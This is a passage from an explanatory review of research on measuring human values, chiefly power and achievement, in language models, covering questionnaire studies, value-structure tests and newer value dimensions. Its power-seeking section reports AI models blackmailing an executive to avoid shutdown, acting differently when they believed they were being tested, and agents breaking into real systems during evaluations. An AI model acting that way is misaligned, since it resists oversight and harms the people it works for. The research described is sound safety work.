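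Some of these labels probably arose by chance. Testing 520 responses against ten values takes 5,200 tests. With 46 raters, a correlation beyond ±0.3 occurs by chance about 4 per cent of the time, so there would be roughly 220 such correlations if no response had anything to do with values. The researchers found 549, so more than half of the labels are probably real, but a substantial minority may not be.

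The researchers checked the labels against the value circle. When a response correlated with two values in the same direction, those values were 1.59 steps apart on average, compared with 3.54 steps when it correlated with them in opposite directions. But chance correlations would tend to produce the same pattern, because the raters' own PVQ scores already follow the circle. For example, a response that correlated with power by accident would tend to correlate with achievement too.

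The table gives scores for some of the better-known models. Zero is the model's own average over all items.

| Model | Benevolence | Security | Tradition | Power | Achievement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 0.53 | 0.30 | −0.53 | −0.22 | −0.24 |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 0.82 | 0.28 | −0.18 | −0.40 | −0.50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.65 | 0.45 | −0.65 | −0.35 | −0.33 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.07 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.03 |
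| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.65 | 0.49 | −0.14 | −0.34 | −0.37 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.78 | 0.34 | −0.55 | −0.20 | −0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 0.84 | 0.27 | −0.55 | −0.29 | −0.31 |
| Grok 2 (xAI) | 0.64 | 0.48 | −0.56 | −0.29 | −0.47 |

Achievement was below the model's own average in 42 of the 44 models and below power in 36. Power was the lowest value in only two, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet, while tradition was the lowest in 22. This order differs from the usual human one, but *Value Portrait* reports no human averages on the same items, so people might not produce their usual order on them either.

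Claude 3.5 Haiku rated nearly everything alike, with all ten scores between −0.03 and 0.07, so its power score of zero doesn't show that it favours power more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet does.

In all three studies, models rate universalism high and power and achievement low. The newest models tested date from spring 2025, and their developers have since replaced them.

### Why security is low in one study and high in another

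Hadar-Shoval and colleagues found that models scored low on security, while most models in *Value Portrait* scored high on it. These findings are compatible because the first compares models with people, while the second compares each model's security score with its own average across values. Suppose people typically have a centred security score of 0.6 and a model scores 0.3. The model's score is low compared with people's but high compared with its own average, which centring sets to zero.

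The items also differ. A PVQ-40 security portrait describes a man who wants the state to watch for threats "from within and without", and an assistant might well avoid agreeing with that. The advice items measure something milder. One response suggests that a person who habitually spends on impulse look for thrills in free adventures such as urban exploration, and people who value security tended to reject it (−0.34). A model that prefers careful advice will score high on security even if it has no view about the state.

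An experiment with GPT-4o supports this explanation. When the researchers told the model it valued benevolence, its benevolence score rose by only 0.11 while its security score rose by 1.08. They conclude that GPT-4o doesn't understand benevolence very well. It seems at least as likely that GPT-4o's benevolence score was already high and that the security items partly measure considerate, cautious advice.

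### What the power and achievement items can refer to

A chatbot that only answers messages has none of the income, career or acquaintances that the portraits take for granted. An agent has somewhat more. An agent here means a language model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a company's files, and take many steps to finish a task. The table covers the main things the power and achievement portraits describe.

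| What the person in the portrait wants | Value | Chatbot without tools | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| To be rich and own expensive things | Power | Nothing it could own | A budget or computing time, which belongs to someone else |
| To have people do what he says | Power | Users may follow its advice | It may direct other agents or assign work to people |
| To make the decisions and lead | Power | It decides only what to write | It can act with or without asking for approval |
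| To have people admire him | Achievement | Users praise or rate its answers | The same, plus reviews of finished work |
| To be ambitious and get ahead | Achievement | No career to advance | No career, but it could seek harder tasks or a larger role |
| To be successful | Achievement | Giving a good answer | Finishing the task |

The wealth items apply least well to AI models. An agent might manage a $10,000 advertising budget, but the money belongs to its client, and nothing in the agent's situation corresponds to owning an expensive watch.

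Wanting to make the decisions translates much better to AI models, because observers can see whether a coding agent asks before it deletes a directory. Wanting to be obeyed falls somewhere in between. An agent that coordinates other agents tells them what to do because that is its job, so if it agrees with the portrait, it might be describing its job accurately without wanting to command.

A model can get a low power score just by taking the wealth items literally. Suppose a model has no priorities and answers 4 to every portrait in the PVQ-RR except the three about wealth, which it answers with 1 because it owns nothing. Its average over all 57 items is 3.84 and its average over the six power items is 2.5, so its centred power score is −1.34. In people, the medians for the two parts of power are −1.33 and −1.40, so the model would appear to reject power about as much as people usually do,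 only because it answered the wealth items truthfully.

A study that reports only one power score can't show this. Researchers could easily publish separate dominance and resources scores from the PVQ-RR, or the answers to individual items from the PVQ-40.

### Rival readings of a low power score

A low power score may reflect **a real disposition** to give little weight to status and control. If so, the score should stay low under different wordings and on items that never mention power, and the model should pass up easy chances to take control. The scores in *Value Portrait* are some evidence for this, because its items are indirect. But a model can also reject a power item because it's a bad answer. The response about women's looks, which suggests that tall women "command presence and elegance", correlates with power at 0.48. An assistant might dislike it because it's shallow or because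 it barely answers the question.

Hadar-Shoval and colleagues also tested whether the value scores predict choices. They gave the four chatbots a mental health dilemma in which one option reflected universalism and the other power. Every model chose universalism in all ten runs. They take this as support for the value scores, but because no model chose differently, the test can't show whether a lower power score goes with a stronger preference for universalism. Every other reading discussed here also predicts that choice.

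**The score may reflect a trained rule about what an assistant should say.** Developers train assistants to be polite, helpful and unthreatening, and a model may have learned from this that an assistant shouldn't claim to want money or obedience. If so, the model should reject obvious power items more firmly than disguised ones, and its score should rise when a prompt gives it another character. The score may also change when the developer changes the training.

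Some evidence supports the last two predictions. Telling GPT-4o that it valued power raised its power score by 0.55 and its achievement score by 0.49, and lowered universalism by 1.10. Between the September 2024 and January 2025 versions of the model Mistral Small, power fell from −0.02 to −0.20 and achievement from −0.02 to −0.52. *Value Portrait* suggests that instruction tuning and safety training may explain the common profile, because both encourage socially desirable answers. Hadar-Shoval's team came close to asking for the rule directly in its prompt.

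It isn't obvious how a trained rule differs from a real disposition. People learn much of their dislike of bossiness from parents and teachers, and we don't call it fake for that reason. Calling the rule a disposition seems fair if it governs what the model does with its permissions as well as what it says about itself. A model whose rule covers only statements about itself will disclaim any interest in control and then take control when a task rewards doing so.

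**A score may be a truthful report that the item does not apply.** The clearest evidence for this reading comes from the explanations that models gave in *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*. On an item about success and impressing people, DeepSeek wrote, "As an AI, I don't have personal goals". Gemini also denied any personal desire to impress others, but it added that its developers evaluate its performance, which it considered somewhat similar to success, and chose "a little like me". The two models described their situation in much the same way, and their ratings differed because only Gemini accepted the analogy between evaluation and success. These explanations may not reflect how the models arrived at their ratings, and DeepSeek's sentence could be a phrase it learned in training.

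If models were just taking the items literally, they should rate wealth lower than making decisions, and their power scores should rise when a prompt gives them a budget and a team to manage. They should choose a "does not apply" option when offered one. They should also give low ratings to other portraits that presuppose a human life, but the self-direction results suggest otherwise. One self-direction portrait describes a man who likes to be free "to choose his activities for himself". This fits a chatbot about as badly as being rich does, yet three of the four models that Hadar-Shoval and colleagues tested scored above the human median on self-direction. Literalness also doesn't easily explain the answers to the advice items, because a model doesn't need money of its own to have an opinion about who should cook. At most, inapplicability explains part of the low scores on the standard questionnaires.

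**The scores may copy the common human ranking of values.** Language models learn from human writing, in which people praise kindness and criticise those who grasp for power. A model might reproduce this ranking without applying it to itself. If so, it should put benevolence near the top, achievement in the middle and power last, and a base model, which has not been trained as an assistant, should rank them similarly. The low power scores fit this explanation, but the achievement scores are too low. All four models in the study by Hadar-Shoval and colleagues scored below the human median on achievement, and most models in *Value Portrait* placed it below power. Models may start from the human ranking, but something else seems to push achievement down.

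The trained rule is the most plausible source of that push. Society accepts moderate ambition in people, but an assistant that talked about getting ahead of others would sound odd or even alarming. The two readings therefore predict nearly the same score for power but different scores for achievement, which makes achievement the more informative score. None of the four readings excludes the others, and all of them could easily contribute to a single low power score.

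### Achievement and training to do tasks well

A low achievement score may seem strange, because companies reward models in training for correct answers and working code, and then advertise their benchmark results. Someone who knew only this might expect achievement to be a model's highest value.

Schwartz's achievement value concerns success in other people's eyes, not doing a task well. Training a model to do tasks well therefore doesn't necessarily make it value recognition, although training on human ratings rewards something close to approval.

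The confusion can also raise the score. If a model understands "successful" as "good at completing tasks", it may agree with the portrait because it is trying to be useful. Gemini's answer was a mild case of this. The pattern across items is more useful than the average for telling this explanation from others. A model that is trying to be useful should rate the items that mention ability or success higher than those about admiration or doing better than others. A model that is indifferent to achievement in Schwartz's sense, or is following a rule of modesty, should rate admiration and doing better than others lowest. A model that takes the items literally should rate getting ahead in life lowest.

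The choice of instrument matters for the same reason. The SVS counts "capable" as an achievement item, and a model is likely to describe itself as aiming to be capable, so the SVS could well produce higher achievement scores than the PVQ-RR.

*Value Portrait* told GPT-4o that it valued achievement and gave it Schwartz's original definition, but the model's achievement score rose by only 0.19, while its self-direction score rose by 0.63. Its achievement score rose more when it was told to value power. GPT-4o may have interpreted achievement as pursuing one's own goals with skill, which is closer to self-direction. The achievement labels may also be noisy.

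### Whether models recognise the two values in text

If models confuse these values when they read about other people, their answers about themselves are harder to interpret. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, July 2026) tested this with 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of the ten values. Each model had to name the value that a text expressed most clearly and two alternatives. The prompt named the values but didn't define them.

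Across the 20 models in the main analysis, the first choice was correct 68 per cent of the time, and the three choices included the correct value 89 per cent of the time. People find the task difficult too. Two language models supplied the reference labels, and individual human annotators agreed with those labels 78 per cent of the time. The two people who annotated each text agreed with each other only 62 per cent of the time.

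The researchers looked for mistakes that happened more often than a model's overall tendency to use certain labels would explain. Eight kinds of mistake recurred across models. One was labelling security as power, which happened 4.28 times as often as expected. In the texts that many models got wrong this way, someone was typically controlling a situation to protect people, and the models treated the control as domination. Another was labelling achievement as self-direction. GLM-4.7-Flash, a Chinese model, did this with 41 per cent of the achievement texts, usually a sign that it had picked up on the independence in the text but missed the goal.

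Chetvergov's team audited six kinds of mistake case by case, and none was a confusion of power with achievement. Models may still mix the two up, but each value is more prominently confused with something else. These errors can also offset each other in a combined total. Power and achievement together made up 19.95 per cent of the reference labels and 19.81 per cent of the models' labels, even though the models wrongly included some texts in the group and wrongly left out others.

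The finding about security matters most for researchers who use a language model to label the values in another model's output. The labelling model could label an agent as valuing power because it locked an account to stop a thief. The effect on a questionnaire is probably smaller, since a portrait of someone who wants people to obey is less open to interpretation. The experiment used one Russian prompt, and adding definitions or examples might prevent some of the mistakes.

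### Valuing power and seeking it

Even a perfectly valid power score would not show whether a model seeks power, because an agent can want control purely as a means to another goal. For example, a charity director may fight for a larger budget only to help more people.

Suppose that finishing a task is worth $V$ to an agent. With its present access, it will succeed with probability $p_0$, and with more access, the probability is $p_1$. Getting the access costs $c$ in effort and risk. Let $w$ be the value the agent places on having the access for its own sake. Taking the access is worthwhile if

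$$(p_1 - p_0)V + w > c$$

If $V$ is 100, more access raises the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.9, and getting that access has drawbacks of 10, then an agent that is indifferent to power ($w = 0$) still has a net gain of 30 − 10 = 20 from getting it. An agent would hold back only if $w$ were below −20, meaning that it actively disliked having the access. The PVQ doesn't distinguish indifference from dislike, because "not like me at all" is its lowest answer for both. The −1 answer on the SVS makes that distinction possible, at least in principle.

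The argument for instrumental convergence generalises this. Steve Omohundro made an early version in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Nick Bostrom developed it in *Superintelligence* (2014). They argue that agents with very different final goals will often want the same means, such as resources and continued operation, because these help with almost any goal.

Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a mathematical version in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a toy example of the idea, an agent must choose between a door to one room and a door to a corridor with three rooms. If each of the four rooms is equally likely to be the one it wants most, the corridor is the right choice three times out of four. The agent therefore usually picks the door that offers more options, even though it attaches no value to having them.

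The argument's main weakness is that its assumptions don't fit actual language models. Developers don't choose goals at random, and trained models don't plan optimally. Seeking more access can also waste time when the task is small. The argument shows why a model with a low power score could still seek power, but we need experiments to measure how often models do.

Pan and colleagues built an early test, the MACHIAVELLI benchmark (2023), from 134 text adventure games with over half a million scenes. They labelled the scenes for harmful behaviour, including power-seeking, and found some tension between earning points and behaving ethically. Prompting language-model agents to behave morally reduced the harm. The models tested are now old, and taking power in a game may simply be a good way to play it.

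*Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, used more realistic office scenarios in which 16 models had access to email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive who was about to shut it down was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96 per cent of runs. Blackmail is power-seeking in the relevant sense because it gains control over a person, and the models could use that control to avoid being shut down whether or not they cared about status or command.

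The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid the shutdown, so 96 per cent is not an estimate of how often models would blackmail someone in ordinary use. In a variant, they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. The model used blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in 7 per cent of those where it concluded it was being tested. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into real organisations' systems during evaluations.

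None of these experiments shows whether the models valued the control itself. In *Who wants Power?*, the economists Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025) measured how much people want influence over other people's outcomes, controlling for everything else they could gain from it. They found such a preference in general population samples from six countries, though its strength varied a lot between individuals. Researchers could try something similar with an agent by offering it permissions that are of no use for its task. If the agent declined those but took every permission that helped, its low power score would be accurate, but its operator would still have to watch what it did with the permissions it took.

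## Whether the human value structure holds for models, and what has been proposed instead

In Schwartz's theory, power gets part of its meaning from its conflict with universalism and benevolence. If a model's ratings show no such conflict, its power score reflects only how it answered a few items about wealth and commanding others, not how it would trade power off against other values.

A model can rank values much as people do without reproducing the human value structure. Rozen and colleagues had Gemini Pro answer the PVQ-RR under 300 different names. At temperature 0, its ranking of the 19 values by average score correlated at about 0.84 with the human ranking. But the values didn't correlate with one another across names as they do across people. Comparing rankings can't detect this difference, so it has to be tested separately.

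### Testing for the circle

The test is the one psychologists use on people, and it needs many completed questionnaires. Researchers turn the correlation $r_{ij}$ between each pair of values into a distance. One common conversion is

$$d_{ij} = \sqrt{2(1 - r_{ij})}$$

which gives 0 for a correlation of 1 and 2 for a correlation of −1. Multidimensional scaling then searches for 19 points on a plane whose distances match these as closely as possible. The match is rarely perfect, because 19 values have 171 distances between them and a flat map can't usually fit them all.

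The map has no natural orientation, since turning it leaves every distance unchanged. Before comparing it with the human map, researchers therefore shift and rotate it until the two overlap as well as they can, a step called Procrustes analysis. If $h_i$ is the position of value $i$ on the human map and $m_i$ its position on the model's rotated map, the misfit is

$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{19} \lVert h_i - m_i \rVert^2$$

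The standard version of the procedure also scales both maps to the same overall size, so $D$ lies between 0 (identical) and 1. By a rough calculation, two unrelated random arrangements of 19 points would then have an average misfit of about 0.92.

Rozen and colleagues ran this test on their six models with five prompts, 300 times for each prompt at each temperature. One prompt was plain, two supplied a name or demographic details, and one used a short persona that the model had written. The fifth, the "value anchor", told the model to answer as a person with a particular priority, described in words from a different values questionnaire. The table shows the misfit at temperature 0.

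| Model | Plain | Value anchor | Demographic details | Self-written persona | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 2 9B (Google) | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 2 27B (Google) | – | 0.16 | – | 0.31 | 0.23 |

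Under the plain prompt, GPT-4's map resembled the human one about as much as a random scatter would. The value anchor produced a recognisable circle in all six models. It also did so at temperature 0.7, with misfits from 0.10 to 0.22, and when the two Llama models were given the items one at a time. Results under the plain prompt were much less stable, with Gemma 2 9B's misfit rising from 0.42 to 0.82 when the temperature went up.

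### Having values or knowing how values go together

Rozen and colleagues explain the circle by how an anchor affects the other 18 values. The anchored value gets the highest score, its neighbours on the circle also score high, and scores fall steadily towards the opposite side. In every model except Gemma 2 9B, the average pattern was close to a sine wave.

This is enough to produce the circle. Let $\theta_i$ be the angle of value $i$ on Schwartz's circle and $\theta_a$ the angle of the anchor. A sine-shaped pattern means that the score for value $i$ is

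$$s_i(a) = \mu_i + A\cos(\theta_i - \theta_a)$$

where $\mu_i$ is the value's average and $A$ is the strength of the anchor's effect. If the anchors are spread evenly around the circle, the correlation between two values across all the runs works out as

$$r_{ij} = \cos(\theta_i - \theta_j)$$

Neighbouring values, about 19 degrees apart, then correlate at 0.95, and values on opposite sides correlate at −1. Multidimensional scaling with the distance formula above places the values on a perfect circle.

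The researchers chose anchors for every value on the circle, but the models supplied the relationships between the values. The prompt did not include the information that a person devoted to obeying laws probably cares about tradition and has little interest in novelty, yet the models' answers correctly reflected this. Rozen and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned these relationships in pre-training, from text in which people express their values, or in later training.

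Either way, this is knowledge about people. A model can reproduce how people's values fit together without holding those values, just as a novelist who has never wanted money can write a convincing miser. The models may even have learned the pattern from psychology papers, since Schwartz's circle appears in many of them. When GPT-4 wrote its own personas, without being told which values to hold, it fitted the human structure almost as well (0.25) as it did with anchors (0.23), which weakens the suspicion that the anchors alone produced the fit. But these personas are still characters, and they worked clearly less well than anchors for the other five models.

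The average scores under anchoring also depend on the mix of characters the models were asked to play, so they don't describe the assistant. GPT-4's average for achievement was 0.07, almost the same as the human average of 0.08, and the other models ranged from −0.37 to 0.32. All six models scored lower on dominance than humans did, at −1.72 to −2.30 compared with −1.40. The list of 20 anchors includes one about having authority over others and one about money, so a researcher who used these two more often would get a higher power score from the same model.

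(The published list seems to have swapped the labels of these two, calling the wish for authority "power-resources". The values are neighbours, so a swap would barely change the sine wave, and it wouldn't affect the maps, which don't use the labels.)

### What the correlations run across

The poor fit under the plain prompt is weaker evidence against a human-like value structure in the models than it looks. The plain prompt had only two versions, one with male portraits and one with female ones, and the models ran at temperature 0. If their answers had been perfectly repeatable, 300 runs would have given only two distinct sets of scores, and every correlation between two values would have been exactly 1 or −1. Any other variation was presumably noise from the computing hardware. In Gemma 2 27B, the scores for some values didn't vary at all, so Rozen and colleagues couldn't compute the correlations.

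They conclude that language models "cannot be treated as 'individuals'" with coherent priorities, partly because the plain prompt gave hardly any variation or gave inconsistent answers to items for the same value. The inconsistency supports this conclusion, but the lack of variation doesn't, because Schwartz's circle describes how people differ from each other. If one person filled in the questionnaire 300 times, the answers might show no circle at all, because the person's priorities would hardly change and the answers would vary mostly by chance. *Between- and within-person structures of value traits and value states* (Skimina, Cieciuch and Revelle, 2021) treats differences between people and variation within one person as having separate structures, even in humans.

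So a correlation between power and benevolence can mean three quite different things in this literature:

| Correlated across | What a negative correlation between power and benevolence would show |
|---|---|
| Repeated runs of one prompt | Random variation in the model's answers pushes the two in opposite directions |
| Personas given to one model | The model portrays power-loving people as less benevolent |
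| Different models | Models that rate power higher than other models do rate benevolence lower |

The comparison across models is closest to the human test, but it works poorly when the models are alike. If every company trains its assistant to be kind, benevolence scores will all be near the top and vary too little to correlate with other scores. Power and benevolence could still conflict sharply within each model. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to make one model choose between the two in many situations, without giving it a character to play.

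### Measurement invariance

A circle in both groups wouldn't settle whether a model's power score is comparable with a person's. Psychologists approach that question with a model of how each answer comes about. For item $k$, it is

$$x_k = \tau_k + \lambda_k \eta + \varepsilon_k$$

where $\eta$ is how much the respondent holds the value, $\lambda_k$ (the loading) is how strongly the answer depends on it, $\tau_k$ (the intercept) is the answer expected from someone at the zero point of $\eta$, and $\varepsilon_k$ is noise. Measurement invariance comes in three levels, each adding a condition.

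- **Configural invariance** requires the same items to belong to the same values in both groups. Without it, researchers can't assume that the six power items measure one thing in models.
- **Metric invariance**, needed for comparing how values relate to each other, also requires equal loadings.
- **Scalar invariance**, needed for comparing average scores, also requires equal intercepts.

A model that takes the wealth items literally would violate scalar invariance, because its intercepts on those items would be lower than a person's. Scalar invariance already fails between human cultures, so it would be surprising if it held between people and models.

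Testing any of this requires factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables behind the correlations among many items. It usually needs a sample of several hundred respondents. Researchers have far fewer distinct models than that, and many of those are closely related and trained on similar data. They can reach the number by having models play personas, but then they are testing simulated people. Sühr and colleagues did this with personality tests in the study that also measured agreement bias. The answers did not separate into the five traits found in human samples, which is a failure at the configural level.

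### One component behind many questionnaires

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, looked for structure in models' responses without assuming it would match the human one. They gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with one item per request and no persona. For each questionnaire, they ran a factor analysis or a similar procedure and used the first factor to give each model a single score. They then ran principal component analysis on the resulting table of 50 models by 45 scores to find the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation.

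The largest component accounted for 47.1 per cent of the variance between models, and the next two accounted for 12.0 and 6.8 per cent. The largest component's correlation with 32 of the 45 questionnaire scores was above 0.5 in absolute value, and those scores covered subjects as different as empathy, mindfulness and the need for definite answers.

The 47.1 per cent refers to summary scores, not individual answers. Each summary score is the leading factor of its questionnaire and so leaves out much of what was specific to that questionnaire, which probably makes the shared component look larger. No human sample answered the same 45 questionnaires, so we don't know how large the first component would be in people.

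Plisiecki and colleagues call this component the "Pinocchio dimension" because it seems partly to reflect how readily a model claims to have human experiences. Items associated with high scores tended to concern bodily sensations and distress. Telling the models to answer as a typical human reduced disagreement between them most on certain items, and a score that gave those items extra weight correlated at 0.864 with the component. Three psychology students who didn't know the hypothesis also rated 300 items. Items about inner life went with higher scores on the component, and items that made the respondent look good went with lower scores. The second effect was larger.

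Models at one end therefore claim feelings and admit faults, while models at the other end deny feelings and give respectable answers. The student ratings together explained only 22.1 per cent of the differences between items, so most of the component's meaning is still unexplained. Plisiecki and colleagues suspect that the component comes from training assistants to be agreeable without posing as human. They note as a difficulty that models from the same company can score far apart. GPT-5.4-Pro had the lowest score of all, at −10.34, whereas GPT-5.4 scored 1.42.

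This matters for power because an assistant could reject "it is important to her to be rich" for either reason, since agreeing means claiming a human desire and a rather unattractive one. A low power score from a model at GPT-5.4-Pro's end of the scale is about what one would predict from the component alone.

The Schwartz Value Survey was one of the 45 questionnaires, in a version with 30 items rated from 1 to 5. The analysis found three factors among the 35 models that answered every item. This is consistent with the circle, which needs two dimensions, because a general habit of rating everything high or low would add a third. But it doesn't confirm the circle, because we can't tell from the number of factors which values are opposites.

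### Scoring free text instead of ratings

If the human value structure does not appear in models' answers, the method of asking may be the reason. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024) argue in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* that rating scales distort the measurement of models' values, and they score the text that models write instead.

Their method, generative psychometrics, has several steps. One language model (GPT-3.5 Turbo) breaks a text into short statements of what the author cares about, such as "Desire to perform well on the next exam". A second model, a version of Llama 3 that they trained for the purpose, judges whether each statement is relevant to a given value. If it is, the statement's score is

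$$w = p(\text{support}) - p(\text{oppose})$$

where the two terms are the probabilities that the second model assigns to the statement supporting or opposing the value. The author's score is the average over all relevant statements. On 200 questionnaire items for values it hadn't seen in training, the scoring model was right about relevance 90 per cent of the time and about support or opposition 91.5 per cent of the time.

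Ye and colleagues first tried this method on people, using 791 blogs. Multidimensional scaling placed most values near their expected neighbours, but it placed the conservation values too far from the rest. The method is less convincing for power, where its scores for the bloggers had a correlation of 0.0004 with those from an established method that counts value-related words. For achievement, the correlation was 0.14.

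They then scored 17 models' replies to open-ended dilemmas and published a table of correlations for these models, but no map. They report that values close together on the circle tended to correlate positively and distant ones negatively. When the same models filled in questionnaires, nearly all the correlations were positive, as one would expect if some models give higher ratings than others on every value. Centring the questionnaire scores did not produce the expected pattern either.

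The free-text scores also agreed better across theories. Ye and colleagues took four pairs of values that different theories describe in similar terms, such as Schwartz's hedonism and "indulgence" in Geert Hofstede's theory of national cultures. The average correlation within these pairs was 0.57 for free-text scores and 0.21 for questionnaire scores.

For power, the results are mixed. In the published free-text scores for 17 models, power correlates negatively with universalism, as Schwartz's theory predicts. The correlation is about −0.64, much stronger than the −0.15 from the questionnaire. But power also correlates at about 0.19 with both benevolence, which the theory places opposite it, and achievement, which the theory places next to it. With so few models, neither of these two correlations is distinguishable from zero. Another probable reason is that the scores vary little, with every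 model between 0.87 and 1.00 on benevolence and between 0.87 and 0.97 on achievement.

The power scores are also based on very little text. Of the 19,910 judgements about the models' statements, 7,188 concerned achievement and only 201 concerned power, or about 12 per model. About 30 per cent of the power judgements had the opposite sign from their model's average, compared with 4 per cent for achievement. Power scores were negative for 14 of the 17 models, and the three exceptions were small versions of Alibaba's Qwen 1.5.

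Achievement scores are low in most questionnaire studies but close to the maximum here, most likely because the scoring model counts any concern with doing well as achievement, and a chatbot's advice is full of goals, effort and good results. Much of that would not count as achievement in Schwartz's sense, because nobody in the text is seeking admiration.

A more basic problem with using free text to test the circle is that the circle may come from the scoring model, much as it came from knowledge about people in the anchoring experiment. Ye and colleagues suggest that their results look more coherent partly because the scoring model has learned how values correlate. If it has learned that kindness and domination are opposites, it may mark a kind sentence as opposing power even when the sentence has nothing to do with power. Researchers could check this by taking each model's power score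 from one set of replies and its universalism score from a separate set, with a different scorer for each. If the negative correlation remained, it would be much better evidence about the models.

### Dimensions taken from models' own output

Other researchers derive new dimensions from what models produce instead of looking for the human values. Contreras's questionnaire about chatbot behaviour takes a similar approach, although people wrote its items.

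*Beyond Human Norms* (Biedma, Yi and colleagues, 2024) introduced ValueLex, which is based on the idea from personality psychology that a language will have words for the differences between people that matter most. The researchers had more than 30 models generate words for their own values, then used factor analysis and grouping by meaning to reduce the words to three dimensions, which they named competence, character and integrity. A model asked to name its values may well repeat what its developer has trained it to say about itself, so the dimensions could describe how AI companies want their models to present themselves better than they describe how the models make choices.

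*Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025), from the group that developed generative psychometrics, proposes five factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. It derives them from values collected from text that models write, not from their self-descriptions. Because it relies on the same kind of automatic scoring, some of the structure could also come from the scorer.

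Unlike these two projects, Anthropic has worked with real conversations. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) used an automated tool to identify 3,307 values that Claude 3 and 3.5 models stated or demonstrated in hundreds of thousands of chats. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* reduced this list to a few axes. Researchers merged the 3,307 values into 339 broader ones and sampled 309,815 conversations in which users had given Claude a subjective task, with about 5,000 for each combination of three models and 20 languages. A Claude model then marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in every conversation.

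The researchers adjusted statistically for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, then looked for values that tended to appear together. Four axes resulted:

| Axis | Values at one end | Values at the other end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference – caution | Accommodation, respect for preferences | Responsible guidance, harm reduction |
| Warmth – rigour | Encouragement, positive framing | Accuracy, transparency |
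| Depth – brevity | Nuance, critical thinking | Brevity, compliance |
| Candour – execution | Honesty, intellectual humility | Results, optimisation |

Together the four axes capture about 15 per cent of the variation left after the adjustment. This figure isn't comparable with the 47.1 per cent from Plisiecki and colleagues, because they analysed 45 scores that were already summaries, while Anthropic analysed 339 yes-or-no labels. If those labels had been unrelated and equally variable, four axes would have captured only about 1.2 per cent, so the structure is real, though most of the variation between conversations lies outside it.

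The models differ only slightly on these axes. Opus 4.7 averaged 0.24 standard deviations towards caution, and Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.14 towards deference. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61 per cent of the time.

According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, the labelling model was Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models under study. Anthropic checked the labels by hand and with 800 translated conversations, but couldn't rule out remaining bias towards some languages. Anthropic is also encouraged that the profiles match what its staff and users say about the models. The Decoder objects that this isn't an independent check, because the profiles largely match Anthropic's own descriptions.

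Two of the four axes don't have opposite ends either. Depth and brevity could appear in the same conversation, as could candour and execution, although more warmth usually came with less rigour. Schwartz's theory specifies in advance which motives conflict, whereas these axes are a statistical summary of labels. Anthropic says that they describe patterns in Claude's responses without attributing values to Claude as an agent.

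### What is lost without the human comparison

The new dimensions describe differences that users notice. Someone choosing a model to review a contract would learn more from a caution score than from a hedonism score. But a caution score of 0.24 is relative to the average of three Claude models, and nobody knows where a lawyer or a doctor would fall on the same scale. Researchers can at least compare a PVQ score with human norms, although the lack of invariance makes the comparison uncertain.

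The systems also differ from each other, with three, five and four dimensions that only partly overlap, because each depends on which models the researchers included, what text they collected and how they grouped it. Schwartz's theory predicted an order of values, which researchers then tested in dozens of countries. Independent groups have not tested any of the new systems in a comparable way, using different models and scorers.

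None of the proposed alternatives has a dimension for power, which is the more serious loss for AI safety. The statistical methods pick out whatever varies most across ordinary text, and assistants seldom say anything about wanting control. Even with questions written to bring out each value, only about 1 per cent of the judgements that Ye and colleagues collected concerned power. If a model tried to gain control in one conversation out of 100,000, the four Anthropic axes would barely change, even though users would care far more about that conversation than about the model's warmth.

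Researchers could combine the two approaches. They could ask human advisers to answer a sample of the same user questions, then label those replies in the same way to give the new axes a human norm. They could also add situations in which a model has something to gain from taking control, so that power scores could vary.

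## Whether value scores predict what models write and do

A power score would be most useful if it helped predict what a model does when nobody is asking about its values. Researchers have compared models' value scores with the text the models write and the options they pick in described situations. None of the studies below compares a value score with what an agent does with tools, such as moving money or changing its own permissions, where power-seeking could do the most damage.

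### The probability of everyday replies

Song and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether Schwartz value scores predict what models write. They gave the PVQ-40 and the PVQ-21 to eight open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS families, then measured how likely each model was to write the 520 labelled replies in *Value Portrait*. In *Value Portrait* itself, models rated these replies. Unlike a rating, the probability does not rely on self-description, because a model can assign a high probability to a reply without claiming to agree with it.

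A model's probability for a whole reply is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, and taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. For each query $q$, the researchers average the log probabilities of the replies labelled with value $v$, which gives a figure $a_{v,q}$. They then average these figures over the $n_v$ queries that have at least one such reply, so the value's score is

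$$L_v = \frac{1}{n_v} \sum_{q} a_{v,q}$$

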